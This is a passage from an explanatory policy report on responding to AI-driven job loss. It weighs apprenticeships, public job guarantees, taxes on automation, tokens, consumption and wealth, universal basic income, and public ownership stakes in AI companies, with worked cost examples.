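Apprenticeships can grow quickly with large subsidies, as in France, where the number of apprentices more than doubled to a million in five years. A million American trainees at $10,000 each would cost $10 billion a year, compared with roughly $500 million for training vouchers under the federal programme. American Compass would take the money from existing subsidies for higher education. A proposal published by Brookings would make firms that automate entry-level jobs pay into a fund for placements modelled on doctors' residencies. Such a levy would again require someone to decide which vacancies AI had removed.

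The evidence for apprenticeships is promising but weak. Jacobs and Canedy found that apprenticeships had the best results of any kind of training in the programme they studied, but only about 2% of the training involved one, and the employers and apprentices had chosen each other.

Apprentices also need to learn work that agents won't soon do. NPower (2026), a nonprofit that trains people for technology jobs, and the Burning Glass Institute examined 30 registered apprenticeships in technology and rated 700 skills on whether AI was likely to automate them or make people better at them. They recommend redesigning the courses around judgment, interpretation, collaboration and knowledge of a particular field. But an apprenticeship may have to include routine tasks that an agent could do more cheaply, because those tasks help teach judgment.

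RAISE US, the institute's partner on its November report, began work in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah in June, according to Fortune. The Maryland governor's office says its project will expand paid service years into healthcare and education and help displaced workers start businesses.

### Making full employment the goal

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, thinks governments should aim to keep everyone in work. In *On AI* (Sperling, 2026), he argues against responding to mass job loss mainly with equal payments to everyone. He would use the gains from AI to create jobs in areas with unmet needs, such as care, education and public services.

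Part of Sperling's argument is about bargaining power. When employers compete for workers, people can refuse bad offers and demand higher pay, and a cheque doesn't give them as much of that power. He also believes that people want to contribute through work, and that long-term unemployment harms them in ways money alone can't repair. His historical example is Franklin Roosevelt, who created public jobs in the 1930s even though his aides told him cheques might cost much less. Sperling cites research that found participants in one of those programmes, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives.

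In *The Solution to the AI Catch-22*, Sperling and Waldman (2026) propose national service for young people who can't get a first job. This would reach people whom wage insurance and unemployment benefits miss, since applicants wouldn't need to have lost a job.

An obvious objection to giving displaced workers public jobs is the cost. If unemployment rose from 4% to 10%, about 10 million more Americans would be out of work. Employing them all at $60,000 each, including supervision and equipment, would cost the government more than $600 billion a year, or about 2% of national output. The net cost would be lower, because the government would save on benefits and the work would have some value. At the same cost per person, a programme for a million young people would cost $60 billion a year.

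The quality of the jobs may be harder to fix. Childcare workers in California typically earn less than a living wage, and a laid-off analyst might see a care job as a loss of both pay and status. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40% of people in federal training already end up in low-paid support work such as nursing assistance, with little chance of advancement. Higher pay would make the jobs better but also more expensive. *What Works?*, a review by Card, Kluve and Weber of more than 200 evaluations from around the world, found that public job schemes did little or nothing to help people get ordinary jobs later. That is a serious weakness in a temporary scheme, but it matters less if the jobs are permanent and useful in themselves.

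Machines may also learn to do these jobs. Anthropic's policy paper *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) acknowledges that if AI could replace people across most of the economy, retraining and help with finding jobs might not be enough to keep everyone employed. Public jobs are less vulnerable because a government can employ a person even when a machine is cheaper. Suppose an hour of care costs $25 from a person and $5 from a robot that needs no supervision. Employing the person then costs the public an extra $20 an hour. That money buys better care if patients much prefer a human carer. Otherwise, it mainly provides the carer with a job, and Sperling's case depends on how much that job is worth to the carer and to society.

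## How could the gains be taxed and shared?

Public jobs, wage insurance and training all cost money. About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). AI companies contribute little so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which profit from AI, received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

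The government also taxes income from capital at a lower rate than income from work. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that the richest fifth of households pay 25.9% of their income in tax on average, but would pay only about 15% on extra capital income from AI. At those rates, replacing the tax on $100 of lost pay takes $173 of new capital income. The difference is smaller for low-paid workers, whose income tax rates may already be below 15%.

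Total revenue could still rise. In the most extreme case that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth for 30 years, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital. Federal debt ends up 49% of GDP lower than it would have been without AI. If the same households received part of the money as pay, debt would be 94% of GDP lower. Much of this improvement comes from assuming that public spending grows more slowly than the economy, and the estimates don't include any new help for people who lose their jobs.

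### Taxing automation

Most economists who have calculated the best tax on robots have found that it is small. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, assume that older workers in routine jobs can't change occupation but young people can choose theirs. A robot tax keeps the older workers' pay higher but lowers output, so it is worthwhile only until they retire. They calculate that the best tax starts at about 5% and disappears within a few decades. Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, used evidence on how robots had changed the pay of different groups to calculate a best tax of between 1% and 3.7%.

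Taxes of this size would hardly affect the use of AI agents. In the earlier one-hour task, the agent costs $2 and saves the firm more than $27 after checking, so a 5% tax takes 10 cents of that saving. The tax would have to be nearly 1,400% to make the firm keep the employee. A small tax changes only the decisions where replacing a person with a machine saves the firm little, so it would still discourage the automation that helps wages least.

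Both calculations concern robots that replace routine work. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes optimal when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that firms may automate more than is good for them as a group. A firm that dismisses staff saves all of their wages but loses little of their spending, because most of it went to other firms.

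The practical objection to taxing automation is that it is hard to define what the tax applies to. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites scholars who doubt that automation taxes can be defined, administered or justified. A warehouse robot is easy to count, but spreadsheets, spam filters and coding agents also replace some human work. Leahey (2026) points to a bill by Senator Kelly that would tax "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data. If that means input data, a ten-page contract might count as two or three units and a large photograph as several hundred, even though reviewing the contract replaces much more paid work.

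Governments could avoid the problem of definition by removing the tax advantages that machines already have. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that American taxes took more than 25% of the return to labour but, after the 2017 tax cuts, only about 5% of the return to equipment and software. Suppose a job costs $30 an hour before tax if a person does it and $33 if a machine does. With taxes of 25% and 5%, the firm pays $37.50 for the person and $34.65 for the machine, so it chooses the machine even though the machine uses more resources. If both were taxed at 15%, it would choose the person.

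Acemoglu and his co-authors calculated that the best system would tax labour at about 18% and capital at about 27%, and would raise employment by about 4%. Cutting payroll taxes would be the simplest step in that direction. According to Dynan and colleagues, abolishing them would make workers roughly 15% cheaper to employ. But payroll taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, which people defend partly because they feel they have earned them. Taxing labour and capital equally also wouldn't save a job that an agent can do for a twentieth of the wage.

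### Taxing use, spending and wealth

A token tax is a tax on AI use, measured in units of text called tokens. Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced a bill in 2026 that would charge large AI companies either 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raises more. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5%, and that the money would create jobs in construction and care. At 3%, the tax would raise $6 billion for every $200 billion of AI revenue.

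Taxes on AI tokens can reduce production. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, study how to tax an economy in which machines do nearly all valuable work. Their summary, *The future of tax policy* (2026), distinguishes AI services that people consume from AI that firms use to produce something else. A tax on someone's AI companion works like a sales tax. A tax on the AI agents a drug company uses for research makes that research more expensive, so the company may do less of it.

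Critics say that the base of a tax on AI "shrinks the moment you tax it", but how much revenue would be lost this way is uncertain. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tested this in a model in which companies supply less AI when the government taxes it. Output settled at about 78% of its untaxed level, and the tax raised 5% to 25% less than it would have if supply hadn't changed. Both figures come from a simulation, not a real tax, but if they are roughly right, the tax would still raise most of the expected revenue while greatly reducing output.

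Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become a main source of revenue if AI displaces human labour. A tax on spending reaches owners as well as workers. It also doesn't penalise building machines, which matters in the earlier model by Korinek and Suh, where wages hold up only if investment outpaces automation. But rich people save much of their income, so a family that reinvests its gains for 50 years pays very little tax in that time. Poor people spend nearly everything, so they need an exemption or a payment to offset the tax.

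Even consumption could become too small a tax base if autonomous AI systems eventually used most resources themselves. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing such systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. Suppose AI systems hold resources worth $1,000 billion that grow by 10% a year. A tax of 10% a year keeps the stock constant and raises $100 billion a year indefinitely. A tax of 2% raises $20 billion at first, but the stock then grows by 8% a year, and annual revenue passes $100 billion after about 21 years. The best rate depends on how much people care about the distant future.

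Taxes on profits and wealth target owners directly. A tax on unusually high profits discourages investment less than a tax on tokens, but it raises nothing from companies that are still losing money. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that California's billionaires paid 0.2% of their wealth a year in individual income tax, and a proposal to tax away 5% of that wealth over five years. Such a tax requires officials to value private companies, and some billionaires would move away. A simpler reform would change the American rule that wipes out the tax on an asset's past gains when its owner dies. That rule helps preserve the kind of dynasties that Trammell and Patel expect.

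### Workers who lose, workers who build

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, use AI's effects on pay to determine whom to tax. Their model divides workers into three groups. Replaceable workers, such as customer service staff and routine coders, do work that AI can also do. Builders, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to produce AI but can also work elsewhere. The remaining workers, such as nurses and managers, use AI but neither build it nor compete with it.

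A firm can hire a replaceable worker or buy the same work from an AI, so both must cost the same. If one builder can produce enough AI to do the work of four replaceable workers, builders earn four times as much as replaceable workers. The table applies Jackson and Kanik's formulas to a case in which the two groups start equal in size, everyone earns 100 before AI, and only builders produce AI. The last two columns show two possible taxes on builders' pay, whose proceeds go to replaceable workers.

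| Replaceable workers matched by one builder's AI | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of remaining workers | Pay of builders | Tax that restores replaceable workers' old pay | Tax that gives everyone equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | none | none |
| 2 | 69 | 104 | 139 | 22% | 25% |
| 4 | 46 | 116 | 186 | 29% | 38% |
| 20 | 17 | 177 | 336 | 25% | 48% |

The remaining workers' pay rises at the same rate as output. The tax rate needed to restore replaceable workers' old pay rises and then falls, because builders eventually earn so much that a smaller share of their pay is enough. Sharing the gains equally requires a rate that keeps rising. Retraining replaceable workers as builders raises the pay of those who switch, but in this model it doesn't narrow the pay gap, which depends only on how productive AI is.

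If replaceable workers can also help produce AI, for instance by testing it, their pay eventually stops falling and then rises with output. But if AI takes over that work too, the pay gap keeps widening.

A monopoly supplier of AI would charge more and sell less than competing suppliers would. Replaceable workers would then lose less, builders would gain less, and output would be lower. Jackson and Kanik find that a tax on the monopoly's profits can't compensate replaceable workers at first, because AI pushes down the pay of all of them as soon as it can compete with them, while the monopoly is still selling very little. In their simulation, profits cover these workers' losses only when one builder's AI does the work of about six of them. They prefer to cap the price at its competitive level, or tax away the whole monopoly profit, and then tax those who gain from producing AI. This leaves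 every group of workers better off than under monopoly.

This result depends on people working just as much when taxes rise and on builders staying in the country. Builders are also far scarcer in reality than in the table, and the required tax rises with the number of replaceable workers per builder. In the competitive version, all income is pay, so shareholders receive nothing. Jackson and Kanik suggest reading "builders" broadly, to include owners of scarce chips, energy, land and data. That makes their proposal closer to a tax on the AI industry's rents than a tax on engineers.

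### Cash for everyone

A universal basic income pays everybody a regular sum whether or not they work. From 2020 to 2023, the nonprofit OpenResearch ran the largest American test of unconditional cash. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and compared them with 2,000 similar people who received $50 a month. The participants were 21 to 40 years old when they enrolled.

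According to the first results, published in 2024, the larger payment lowered the share of recipients in work by about two percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Their income from other sources fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the comparison group, roughly an eighth of the payment. Recipients spent about $310 a month more, mostly on food, rent and transport, and gave more to others. They used most of the freed time for leisure and did not move into better jobs. Their stress fell in the first year, but the improvement faded.

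The effect on work is modest, but the trial can't show what a permanent payment to everyone would do. People may be slow to leave a job for an income that ends after three years, and nobody raised taxes to fund it. Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Jones and Marinescu found that it did not reduce employment overall, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. That payment is permanent, but it is usually only one or two thousand dollars a year. Dynan and colleagues also point out that people working less would be a smaller problem if AI left too few jobs.

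The cost is a bigger obstacle. For about 260 million American adults,

260 million × $1,000 × 12 = $3.12 trillion a year

The $3.12 trillion total is roughly a tenth of GDP. Raising it would take about two thirds of the record corporate profits of 2026, or a tax of about 15% on all consumer spending. With the spending tax, someone who spends $40,000 a year would pay $6,000 and receive $12,000, and someone who spends $80,000 would break even. The net transfer is therefore much smaller than $3.12 trillion, but the government still has to collect the full amount. Paying $12,000 each to only 10 million unemployed people would cost $120 billion, though it would weaken their reason to take a job.

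Many people want work as well as money. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans how people should get an income if machines did almost all paid work. Of those surveyed, 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% chose a universal payment. In an experiment in a refugee camp, work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone, and two thirds of those employed were willing to work for a while without pay.

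### Owning a share

Governments could instead give citizens part ownership of the companies. Dynan and colleagues see several advantages over taxing profits. A later Congress can cut a tax more easily than it can give away shares, companies have less reason to hide income from their owners than from tax collectors, and people may regard a dividend as their own money.

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the largest transfer, a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, paid in shares that would go into a public fund. The fund would pay dividends and support housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). About seven in ten Americans in a June survey supported a fund that held half the companies' stock (Schena, 2026). President Trump, who had already taken public stakes in Intel and IBM, was also considering stakes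 in AI companies, but no legal mechanism existed (Stan, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a 5% government stake in each leading AI company (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, 2026).

At OpenAI's June valuation of $850 billion, these stakes are worth much less per person than people might expect from the headlines. The yearly payments below assume that a fund distributes 4% of its value.

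| Public share of OpenAI | Value per adult | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $163 | about $7 |
| 50% | $1,635 | $65 |

To pay everyone $1,000 a month at that rate, a fund would need $78 trillion, about two and a half times what the United States produces in a year. A stake makes more sense as insurance, because the shares would gain value if AI took most of the economy's income. If AI stays a normal industry, citizens would get little from the stake but wouldn't need much.

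The state also has to decide what to own. A fund limited to AI developers would miss the gains if they went to chip makers or to the firms that use the agents. A fund that buys the whole stock market doesn't have to predict which firms will gain, but it misses private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000. A fund that borrows to buy shares is a bet with public money. The government would also be regulating companies whose profits it shared. If a safety rule cut a company's value by $10 billion, a 5% public stake would lose $500 million and a 50% stake would lose $5 billion.

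Individual accounts would stop politicians from controlling the shares, but people could sell them too early or invest badly. Altman has also suggested giving everyone a slice of computing power to use, sell or donate. If people could sell it freely, it would work much like a dividend whose size depends on the price of computing. In Restrepo's model, where computing eventually earns almost all income, an equal slice would keep growing after wages levelled off. The slice would be worth little if cheaper chips pushed the price of computing close to zero.

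### What the companies propose, and why

OpenAI's ideas, published in April, include a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes on top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week without a pay cut, according to The Decoder. OpenAI calls them early and exploratory. Fortune reported that in June Anthropic committed $200 million to research on economic policy and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains to pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

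In a framework published the same month, Anthropic proposes wage insurance, longer unemployment benefits and ways to share ownership. With unemployment at about 5%, every American would get a capital account, which could hold shares in AI companies. At 10%, the company would support rules that slow displacement, provided they apply to all firms. Taxes on tokens, computing or AI revenue are only candidates for a third stage, when unemployment exceeds historical peaks, and Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate any of them. The House bill would tax AI companies immediately.

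AI companies have an interest in how governments share the gains. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A government that owns part of a company has a reason to keep it in business. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, notes that OpenAI's paper appeared as the company faced pressure from a planned share listing. Still, some of the proposals would cost the companies money. Korinek, an outside expert, holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the Brookings edition of *Public finance in the age of AI* states that the company had no input into the analysis.

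### Countries without AI companies

A fund of American AI shares would benefit Americans, and most other governments can't tax the owners of those companies. They also can't easily raise taxes on capital in their own countries, because investors can move it to a country that taxes it less.

Governments can tax the customers of AI companies. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose in *Token Taxes* a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale, which a government could collect from buyers in its own country wherever the data centre is. Many countries already charge value-added tax on foreign digital services this way. The sums may be small, though. If a Philippine firm replaced a $3 support call with one handled by an AI agent for $0.50, a 10% surcharge would raise five cents per call.

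If the customer is American, the Philippines can't collect even that, because the buyer, the seller and probably the data centre are all abroad. Countries that tax foreign technology companies more directly also risk retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Other governments can still buy shares. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, so Norwegians already receive some of the profits from American AI. Countries that depend on outsourced office work mostly have no surplus to invest, and many would struggle to distribute the returns if they had one. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's population is covered by any social protection scheme.
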